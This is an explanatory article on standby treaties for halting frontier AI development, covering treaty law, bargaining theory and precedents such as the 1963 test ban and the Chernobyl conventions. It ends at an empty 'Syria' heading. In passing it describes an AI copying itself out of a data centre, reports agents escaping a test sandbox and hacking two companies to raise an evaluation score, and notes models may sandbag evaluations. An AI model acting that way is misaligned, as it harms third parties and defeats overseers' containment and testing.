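# Standby agreements for an international halt to frontier AI development

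## What a standby halt agreement is

A standby halt agreement is a text that governments negotiate in advance so that they can stop frontier AI development within days or weeks of deciding to. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. No such agreement exists, but its building blocks can be found in treaties, emergency laws, diplomatic hotlines and researchers' drafts.

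Suppose two governments learn that an AI system has copied itself out of its developer's data centre, and that the engineers cannot locate all the copies. Both governments want comparable projects to stop, at home and abroad, until somebody understands what happened. If they have no agreed text, their diplomats have to settle which projects count as comparable, how long the halt should last, who may inspect whose data centres and what happens if one side cheats. While they negotiate, each government has a reason to let its own laboratories continue. A standby agreement settles these questions in advance, perhaps by years, so the governments mainly have to decide whether to activate it.

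### The basic terms

Developers train a frontier model by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. Lawmakers like the measure because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because the chips' concentrated supply chain makes large stocks comparatively easy to find.

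Experts disagree on where to set the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. These proposals have broadly the same aim, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, so two governments could both endorse "a halt to frontier training" and intend it to cover quite different data centres. Some experts would count only the main training run, while others would add later refinement and the compute a model uses to answer questions. Any threshold also becomes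 outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

A halt is a coordinated stop to specified frontier AI training or research, for a fixed or open-ended period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, campaigns for one. Its 2026 overview, *Summary*, distinguishes a short pause to deal with an acute danger from a long moratorium that lasts until researchers understand the systems well enough to resume. Even under the moratorium, MIRI expects many uses of AI to continue, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine.

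Verification is how parties check that others comply. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, puts it at the centre of a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that such a pact would require each side to be confident enough that the other is also constrained, but would not require trust. Verifying a halt would largely mean checking how many chips there are, where they are, and what they are running.

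### The life of a treaty

Most general rules on making treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified it but treats much of it as customary law. A treaty usually passes through seven stages.

States first negotiate the text, which is usually the longest stage when the subject is contested. Once the delegations have a text they can accept, they adopt it, which fixes the wording but binds no state. States then sign the treaty. For most important treaties, signing announces that a state intends to join and creates a modest legal duty in the meantime. The state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to become a party.

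The fourth stage is domestic approval, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Newspapers often confuse this vote with ratification, which comes afterwards, when the president formally tells the other parties that the country accepts the treaty as binding. The treaty enters into force when a condition in its text is met, often a number of ratifications. This condition can be hard to meet. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and some of them have not ratified it.

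The last element is implementation, which a halt would depend on. Treaties bind states, but private companies do most frontier training. An authority must therefore have the legal power to order a company such as OpenAI to stop a training run, and be ready to use it.

### Three features

A standby agreement adds a step to this sequence or moves one. It has three defining features: the parties have already agreed on the text, its main duties do not yet apply, and the text states how they would take effect.

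Under the second feature, only the duty to halt is dormant. Lesser duties, such as reporting large chip purchases or holding an annual exercise, can apply from the first day. The third feature has two parts that are easy to confuse, the trigger and activation. The trigger is the fact or finding that permits or requires activation, such as a joint finding by two government testing institutes that a model can evade its developer's control. Activation is the act or event that makes the dormant duties apply, such as an exchange of notes between two foreign ministries. A text may make activation automatic once the trigger occurs or leave it to a decision, but a text that states no route to activation is only a draft for later negotiations.

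An immediate halt treaty lacks the second feature because its duties apply once it enters into force, as they would in the ban that Miotti and Wasil propose and in MIRI's draft agreement. A government that signs one has decided to stop. A standby agreement asks for less, since the government decides only on what terms it would stop, but it also secures less.

Companies have their own version, the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take certain measures, up to stopping work, if its model shows a certain dangerous capability. The promises that ten developers made in November 2026, when they joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, are a loose example. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the firms agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut their systems down when things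 go wrong. These promises contain a condition and a duty, but no state has bound itself to another to enforce them. Google and Meta have not signed, and one developer's restraint does not oblige its rivals to do anything.

A standby agreement also differs from the technical capacity to stop training. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt on demand, and "Halt" for the moratorium itself. A standby agreement would be part of the Off Switch's legal infrastructure. Barnett and Scher consider it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. This seems optimistic, because a government that believes it is winning a race may well see a working Off Switch as something its rivals will press it to use.

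The technical means for a halt can also exist without an agreement on using them. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers to stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. The researchers have in mind a pause of about ten years. Such chips would make a halt durable, but an agreement would still be needed to settle who orders the switch in production, on what evidence, and when it ends.

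A hotline lets countries communicate but doesn't commit them to act. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents. Either country could use it to warn the other, but neither would be required to respond to a warning.

### Two hard cases

A treaty that forbids any training run more than ten times the size of the largest so far is an immediate treaty with a generous limit. The prohibition binds every party as soon as the treaty takes effect, and nothing remains to activate. The treaty looks dormant because nobody has to change anything on that day.

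The same number can also serve as the trigger for a standby agreement, if the text requires all parties to stop training once any developer crosses it. Under a ceiling, by contrast, when one laboratory goes over, its government is in breach and the others carry on as before. A ceiling may also fail as a substitute for a halt because, as algorithms improve, a laboratory might build a dangerous system without ever reaching it.

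Some proposals combine a standby halt with an ordinary treaty. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require strict oversight and audits of all development above a compute threshold, and would give an international network of AI safety institutes authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The oversight would apply from the start, but the pause would take effect only if the network used that authority, which makes the pause a standby halt by the definition used here.

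The other hard case is a secret understanding between two leaders that both will stop if either sees a certain danger. This meets the definition, despite being secret, if they or their aides have written down the duties and how to invoke them. International law allows oral agreements to bind, but a purely oral one does not meet the definition because the leaders may remember the conversation differently.

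A recent understanding between the US and China gives some idea of the trouble, even though it was not secret. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. The Chinese account in Global Times'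 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called more broadly for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

The inspectors, regulators and company lawyers needed for a halt cannot prepare to carry out an agreement they have never seen. Secret promises sometimes hold when a small circle of officials can carry them out. In October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and they were gone by the following spring.

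### A ladder of readiness

States can be better prepared than if they had done nothing, even if they stop well short of a full standby agreement. The table lists six positions they could be in and the work they would still have to do in each when a crisis came.

| Rung | What the states already hold | What remains on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis channel | A line for urgent messages and named people at each end | All the substance: definitions, duties, checks, a text, consent to it, orders to companies |
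| 2. Shared definitions | Common meanings for terms such as "frontier training run", and a common way to count compute | What to stop and for how long, who inspects, the legal form, and every later stage |
| 3. Framework convention | A treaty with aims, institutions and procedures, but no specific duty to halt | Negotiating a protocol (a separate treaty with the specific duties), then approving it and bringing it into force |
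| 4. Agreed but unsigned text | Complete wording for the halt | Confirming that governments still accept the wording; signature, approval at home, ratification, entry into force; orders to companies |
| 5. Signed text | The wording, a public commitment, and the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Approval at home, ratification and entry into force, or a legal shortcut around them; orders to companies |
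| 6. Ratified dormant treaty | A binding treaty whose halt duties wait for activation | Establishing that the trigger has occurred, activation, orders to companies, getting inspectors to work |

The rungs of the ladder are legal steps, which do not each take a fixed amount of time. Two leaders with a signed text and enough authority at home might act within the week, while thirty parties to a ratified treaty are still arguing over whether the trigger has occurred. States can also skip rungs, for example by drafting a halt without first concluding a framework convention. Completing the step from the third rung to the fourth in advance probably saves the most time, because the hard bargaining over duties and inspections happens there. However, once parliaments have approved a text, an outdated compute figure in it is harder to correct, unless the drafters provided a simpler way to revise it.

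No halt agreement of any kind, immediate or standby, is in force as of early December 2026. None of the autumn's AI diplomacy commits a state to stop training. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a common framework against AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Neither government has signed the Paris call. The United States did sign an AI declaration with nine partners in November, but News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) shows that it concerns the security of technology and infrastructure. The incident channel between the United States and China will put them on the first rung once it works.

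Neither the American nor the Chinese government looks eager to move toward such an agreement. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The reluctance may not fade as the American lead grows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian recounts repeatedly hearing in Washington that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead of China. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

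## The argument for negotiating before a crisis

A government can doubt that it will ever want to halt frontier AI development and still want the terms of a halt settled in advance, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn. The argument has five premises:

1. A halt may become necessary.
2. The warning may be short, perhaps a matter of weeks.
3. Negotiating a halt from nothing takes longer than that.
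4. Some terms are easier to agree while no one knows who will be ahead when the crisis comes.
5. A text agreed in advance will still be usable when governments need it.

The conclusion is that governments should negotiate the terms of a halt now and leave the decision to halt for later.

The agreement makes a difference only if several of these things are true together. Suppose an official sees a one-in-five chance that a halt becomes necessary, an even chance that the warning then comes but leaves too little time to negotiate, and an even chance that the old text still works. The agreement then has a 5 percent chance of proving decisive. The figures are invented, but at such odds an agreement that might avert a catastrophe is worth a few years of diplomats' time. The case looks weaker if the talks themselves do harm, for instance if governments take more risks because they believe they can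 call a halt later.

### Who makes the case

MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher start from the most pessimistic view. They compare four courses the world could take: countries could build an Off Switch together and probably use it later, the US government could race to build superintelligent AI first, governments could leave the companies largely alone, or governments could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Barnett and Scher judge the risk of losing control of AI to be low only on the Off Switch course. They concede that this course would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and would, also in their judgment, carry a moderate risk of locking in a bad political order.

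In its April 2026 summary of the agenda, MIRI calls a global halt the only sufficient response and recommends the off switch where a halt is not yet politically feasible. It wants work to begin soon because the infrastructure could take years to build and the chip supply chain, now concentrated, may spread before governments act. Monitoring would also help against terrorism, so governments that do not worry about losing control of AI have a separate reason to fund it.

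Anthropic, the frontier developer behind the Claude models, has made a similar request. In its post *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how AI systems are taking over more of the work of building AI. This could end in recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and they expect that Anthropic would use it if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They add that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they do not propose these terms. Their post therefore supports having a standby agreement but does not outline one.

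OpenAI said in a report released the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a reason to prefer an agreement between states to one between laboratories.

The idea gained wider support on 28 July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now or name a treaty, threshold or regulator. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards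 and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

A launch-day copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a rough count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, or about 10 percent of its staff listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. The signatures are good evidence that many senior researchers want the option to slow down, but a poor guide to what the industry's employees think in general.

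Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft and that "pace" was an evasion. Mowshowitz thinks "stop" would have lost many signatures. He is probably right, and the vague wording let people support the same preparations even though they disagree about whether to halt. A treaty has to specify durations and thresholds, so negotiators could not be as vague. Some of the people who signed would presumably withdraw their support once they saw those terms.

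### Whether a halt may become necessary

The claim is only that this may happen, and Anthropic's evidence is meant to support it. Favaro and Clark report that the length of software task a model can complete has been doubling about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. To see whether models can also direct research, the company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about a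 fifth of the time.

These figures support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but they provide little evidence about whether people would lose control of the result. An incident from July 2026 is more relevant to that question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training. The agents went beyond what their developers intended, but the response was a pause at one company, and an international halt would require a larger or more widespread danger.

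Some critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead, Outlook Business reported. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the pause proposal a rhetorical play before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. A proposal can be sound whatever its author's motives, but the criticism is a reason to want outside measurements, because Anthropic produced most of the figures above about itself and even used its own model as the judge.

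Others doubt that progress will continue far enough to endanger anyone. Favaro and Clark say progress could stall if returns to scale diminish, energy or chips run short, or research judgment turns out to need a new idea. They consider this unlikely because none of the trends they measure has slowed yet. A sceptic who thinks a stall is likely can still accept that a halt *may* become necessary, and has a stronger case in objecting to the burden of preparing for one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, answers that objection in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. Ball says he does not know whether or when it will be necessary to slow down, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

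Amodei has also been the most prominent proponent of the view that a halt would be impossible, or worse than carrying on. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt on them. In July, according to Willison, Amodei again warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. This is a strong argument against one company or bloc stopping alone. It has less force against a halt that also binds China and that both sides can check, and Amodei himself signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If nobody can devise such checks, however, his argument succeeds, because neither side could safely keep the promises in a standby text.

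### How much warning governments would get

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, the agents pursued their targets over four days in July before OpenAI shut them down. If automated research worked ten times as fast as people do, a year of ordinary progress would take about five weeks, which may be less time than two governments need to agree on an agenda. Whether research will speed up that much is uncertain. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote when he signed the letter that many experts consider an "intelligence explosion" plausible within two years, but that is a guess about when the danger might come, not how long the warning would last.

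The case for a standby agreement would be weaker if a warning came long before the crisis, since states could then negotiate after it arrived, or if nobody recognised the warning. MIRI points out that there is no guarantee of a "warning shot" before a calamity, and people who favour an immediate halt conclude that waiting for a trigger is unsafe. The events of this summer give them some support. Altman said he had felt the July breach "viscerally". In September the state legislators behind several American AI safety laws wrote that the models' behaviour should serve as "a warning shot to us all", in a statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026). Yet no government responded by halting frontier training, which shows that people can recognise a warning without agreeing that it justifies a halt.

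Negotiators can answer part of this objection by choosing a trigger other than a disaster. They could tie activation to a test result, or let any party call for it without one. Before the US–China talks in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two countries establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would at least give both governments the same list of concerns to watch for. Test results can be misleading because, as MIRI notes, a model may deliberately underperform on an evaluation.

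If the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself, only a halt already in force offers protection, and a standby agreement is second best. It is still better than nothing for a government that will not halt today, provided the government does not use it as an excuse to postpone the decision.

### Whether a crisis would speed the talks

Favaro and Clark think there is no time to start from nothing. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked the destruction of each other's missiles, and say that the infrastructure and trust behind such regimes took decades to build. Governments can agree on a treaty's text much faster, and how fast has to be judged from the negotiations that followed past crises.

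A natural objection is that crises create a will to agree that states lack in calmer times. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon offers a mechanism that would support this objection in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), which divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of several acceptable deals to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. During the bargaining, each side may hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

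In his example, the worse terms are worth 5 units a year more than no deal and the better terms are worth 6 more, so the side that wins the argument gains 20 percent more than the side that loses. Leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest version of this contest, the two sides reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time.

The standard formula for a contest of this kind, known as a war of attrition, gives the same number. A side that holds out loses *c* each year it has no deal. If its rival yields, it gains *s*/*r*, the present value of having the better terms for good, where *s* is the yearly advantage of those terms and *r* is the discount rate. Holding out and giving way are equally attractive when the rival yields at a rate of *rc*/*s* a year. Since either side may yield, the chance of agreement within a year is 1 − e^(−2*rc*/*s*). With Fearon's figures,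 the exponent is −1 and the chance is 63 percent.

If a crisis doubles the cost of having no deal, the chance of agreement within a year rises to 86 percent. In calm times, if the lack of a halt agreement does nobody noticeable harm, *c* is close to zero and the two sides can hold out almost indefinitely. Fearon describes the same pattern in the history of trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only as the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire.

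Nobody can train inspectors or compile an inventory of chips overnight. Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said when she signed the letter that governments and companies cannot reliably build such capabilities during a crisis. Arms control history supports her. Fearon finds that the superpowers' talks in the 1950s were not serious, especially on the American side, at a time when neither country had an acceptable way to monitor the other. Reconnaissance satellites solved much of that problem in the early 1960s, which made it possible to bargain over limits on missiles and missile defences.

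The objection applies to seeking signatures for a full halt in calm times, which may take years. But engineers and lawyers can use those years to develop the compliance checks and draft the text, so that leaders have an agreement ready to sign if they suddenly want one.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, gives the main reason for optimism about early talks. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991), he uses the term "veil of uncertainty", borrowed from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. The philosopher John Rawls had imagined people choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, the parties know who they are but find it hard to predict how a particular arrangement will affect their interests over time.

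Neither Washington nor Beijing knows in advance whose laboratory will lose control of a model. If they negotiate a rule for what a state must do when that happens, each would want it strict enough to protect it from the other's accident and tolerable enough to live with after its own. Once an accident has happened, the state responsible will want a lenient rule and the other a severe one.

Fearon's model gives a reason for pessimism. When states care more about later payoffs and expect to keep dealing with each other (a longer "shadow of the future"), an agreement is easier to enforce, but states also bargain harder because better terms are worth more to them. In his example, if leaders discount the future by 5 percent a year instead of 10, the chance of agreement within a year falls from 63 to 39 percent. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community let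 a deadline set by Congress pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. According to Fearon, they bargained this hard because both expected the result to bind them.

Young and Fearon can both be right, because they describe different quantities. Durability lowers *r*, which raises the reward for holding out. Uncertainty lowers *s*, because a state that cannot tell which version favours it has little to hold out for. Early talks should therefore go best on terms whose effects are uncertain, while negotiating before a crisis brings no advantage on terms with an obvious winner. For example, freezing every country's stock of AI chips at its present size would favour whichever country has the most, and it is clear which country that is. In the SALT I talks of the early 1970s, according to Fearon, the main obstacles were which missiles to count and at what levels,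 and each side could see who gained from each answer.

Fearon also expects bargaining to be easier when the benefits of cooperation last only for a short, fixed time. A first halt of ninety days, for example, would give both sides less to fight over than an indefinite one. But a party that expects the deal to expire soon also has less to lose by cheating.

If governments wait for a crisis, they may get an agreement quickly but on lopsided terms. In Fearon's model, the state that suffers least without a deal holds out longest and gets its way. A country whose laboratories were ahead and undamaged by the crisis might well be in that position. A country that expects to be behind therefore has a reason to negotiate early, while one confident of its lead has a reason to refuse.

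### Whether the text would still work

Not knowing who will be ahead helps governments agree, but by the time they have to activate the agreement, one of them will know it is ahead. The political scientist Dustin Tingley argues that, in general, a party that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to take advantage of its strength. The other party can foresee this, and the more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful conflict now. Similarly, a government that expected its rival to refuse to activate the standby agreement might sign it and keep racing to develop AI.

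Supporters can point out that states mostly keep their treaties. Fearon quotes the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argue that governments would not put so much effort into negotiating treaties unless they expected the treaties to constrain them. He also reports a warning from George Downs and colleagues that states may comply so well because they promise only what they would have done anyway, and that the American and Soviet arms control agreements did not dramatically alter either side's plans. Stopping frontier AI would mean giving up something both governments badly want, so the general record of compliance is weak evidence that they would do it.

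Some agreements survive because each party can see at once whether the other has broken them. Under the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, either superpower could detect a forbidden test and resume its own. Favaro and Clark say that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. A halt would need much more intrusive checks, which states distrust with good reason. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. Inspectors in a data centre would likewise be close to very valuable information.

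Details of the text, such as compute thresholds, would also become outdated. An old text is more likely to save time than to be ready for use unchanged. If negotiators already had an agreed structure and a tested method of inspection, they could spend a crisis updating figures such as the thresholds. Even this modest benefit depends on the leading state still wanting a deal.

### What evidence can settle

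Researchers can study how long negotiations take from an extensive historical record. The effect of uncertainty on bargaining is harder to study. Historians look at talks that took place, and Fearon warns that this misses cases in which nobody bargained seriously because both sides expected any deal to be unenforceable.

The length of the warning is hard to predict because no past case resembles it closely, though better measurements of automated research would narrow the range of reasonable guesses. Trial inspections could test the technical side of whether an agreed text stays usable, but the rest is a prediction about what a leader with an advantage to lose will do under pressure.

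The claim that a halt may become necessary combines a forecast with a judgment about how much risk people should accept. Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. Two officials could both give a standby agreement a 5 percent chance of proving decisive and still disagree about whether that justifies letting a rival's inspectors into their country's data centres.

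## How quickly states have reached agreements after a crisis

In 1986, governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Algeria signed it a year later but did not ratify it until 2004. Whether the treaty counts as quick depends on the endpoint chosen, so it helps to measure three intervals separately: from the crisis to an agreed text, from the agreed text to entry into force, and from entry into force until the parties do what the text requires.

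The table gives all three for four crises that led to agreements and one that did not.

| Crisis and agreement | Drafting clock | Legal clock | Compliance clock | What existed before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 15 April 1912: first convention on safety at sea | 21 months (20 January 1914) | Never stopped; war came before the planned date in July 1915 | Partial, through national laws | National safety rules and a 1906 radio convention |
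| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962: Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 months (25 July 1963) | 11 weeks (10 October 1963) | Zero; the parties had already stopped the tests it bans | Seven years of talks and a 1962 proposal for the same partial ban |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986: conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months (26 September 1986) | 31 days for notification, 5 months for assistance | Depends on the next accident | Advisory guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
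| Chernobyl: Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years (June 1994) | 28 months (24 October 1996) | Reviews every three years | Advisory safety standards |
| Sarin attack in Syria, 21 August 2013: US-Russian framework | 24 days (14 September 2013) | 30 days (14 October 2013) | 8 months for the declared stock | A global treaty and a trained inspectorate |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011: amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety | No agreement | – | – | The convention itself, with regular meetings |

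### The test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators began their final talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text on 25 July, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. It could take effect quickly because only three governments had to ratify it, a requirement set out in the text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

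Those ten days in Moscow followed eight years of argument over a test ban, starting with talks in May 1955. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries designed a monitoring system with 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships, and agreed that inspectors would have to visit some sites to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The three nuclear powers then negotiated in Geneva almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962, and adjourned without a treaty. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. They also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, and for a time about whether the Soviet Union could veto their work.

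Nikita Khrushchev ended the deadlock on 2 July 1963 by offering a test ban that left out underground tests. He had rejected a similar Anglo-American proposal a year earlier. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that each side could already detect tests elsewhere with its own equipment, so the narrower ban did not need the on-site inspections that worried Moscow. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, describes the quick talks as the product of nearly a decade of deliberation.

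*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) points out that the negotiations came only months after the Cuban missile crisis, but that order does not show that the crisis caused them. The State Department attributes the agreement to long years of discussion, which had clarified views and greatly reduced the areas of disagreement. The time to agreement could also be counted from March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with almost double the expected force and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Measured from that accident, the treaty took more than nine years.

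The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in November 1958, well before they signed the 1963 test ban treaty. Each had made its own public statement, but there was no agreed text and there were no inspectors. The halt lasted nearly three years, although France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks. Governments can evidently stop without a treaty for as long as each thinks stopping is in its interest, but those relying on this halt had only two days' notice that it was ending.

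The United States and the Soviet Union needed no time to comply with the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty because neither had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, and Kennedy had promised in June not to be the first to resume. A halt to frontier AI development, by contrast, would start with training runs under way at several companies.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government waited almost three days before announcing it. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, called for experts to draft two agreements. One would oblige states to warn each other of accidents whose radiation might cross a border, and the other would set rules for requesting and giving help. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and finished both texts by 15 August, as the IAEA's *Measures to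 Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September.

The experts could draw on earlier IAEA work. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, Austria complained that the IAEA paid too little attention to the effects of nuclear plants across borders. The IAEA's board asked for a study in February 1982, which led to the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and then to the *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Neither document was binding, but the 1985 guidelines list what a government should tell its neighbours: which facility is involved, what happened and when, what the release consists of, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures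 taken. Article 5 of the notification convention contains nearly the same list. Article 1 also uses the guidelines' reporting threshold, a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

At the last session in August, the Irish expert said that the awakening after Chernobyl had led the group to finish very quickly. The Austrian expert said that turning the guidelines into conventions had taken considerable political will. Both the guidelines and the shock of the accident seem to have mattered, since the guidelines had existed for more than a year without any government managing to make them binding.

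The speed left gaps in the agreement. Austria's expert called the compromise "comparatively low level" because it left out state responsibility and accidents with nuclear weapons. He also wanted states to agree afterwards on the meaning of "radiological safety significance", a trigger they had adopted without defining. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the conference rejected attempts in September to lower the reporting threshold. An AI agreement drafted as quickly could easily contain an equally vague trigger, which would let a government that wanted to keep training argue that nothing serious had happened.

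The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force thirty days later. Three consented on the day it opened for signature, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Other states took longer. The convention bound Australia from October 1987, Austria from March 1988 and Albania only from October 2003, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Compliance was uneven even later. The Inquirer's *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* describes a 2011 report by IAEA experts, who found that Japan had never implemented the agency's convention on cooperation in nuclear emergencies after its own disaster.

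Governments took far longer to establish rules for running reactors safely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to PreventionWeb, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. A government has little to do under a duty to warn its neighbours until it has an accident, whereas its power industry must follow safety rules every day. A halt to frontier AI would interfere with a domestic industry at least as much as the safety rules did, so the five-month conventions are an overly optimistic precedent for it.

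### Syria

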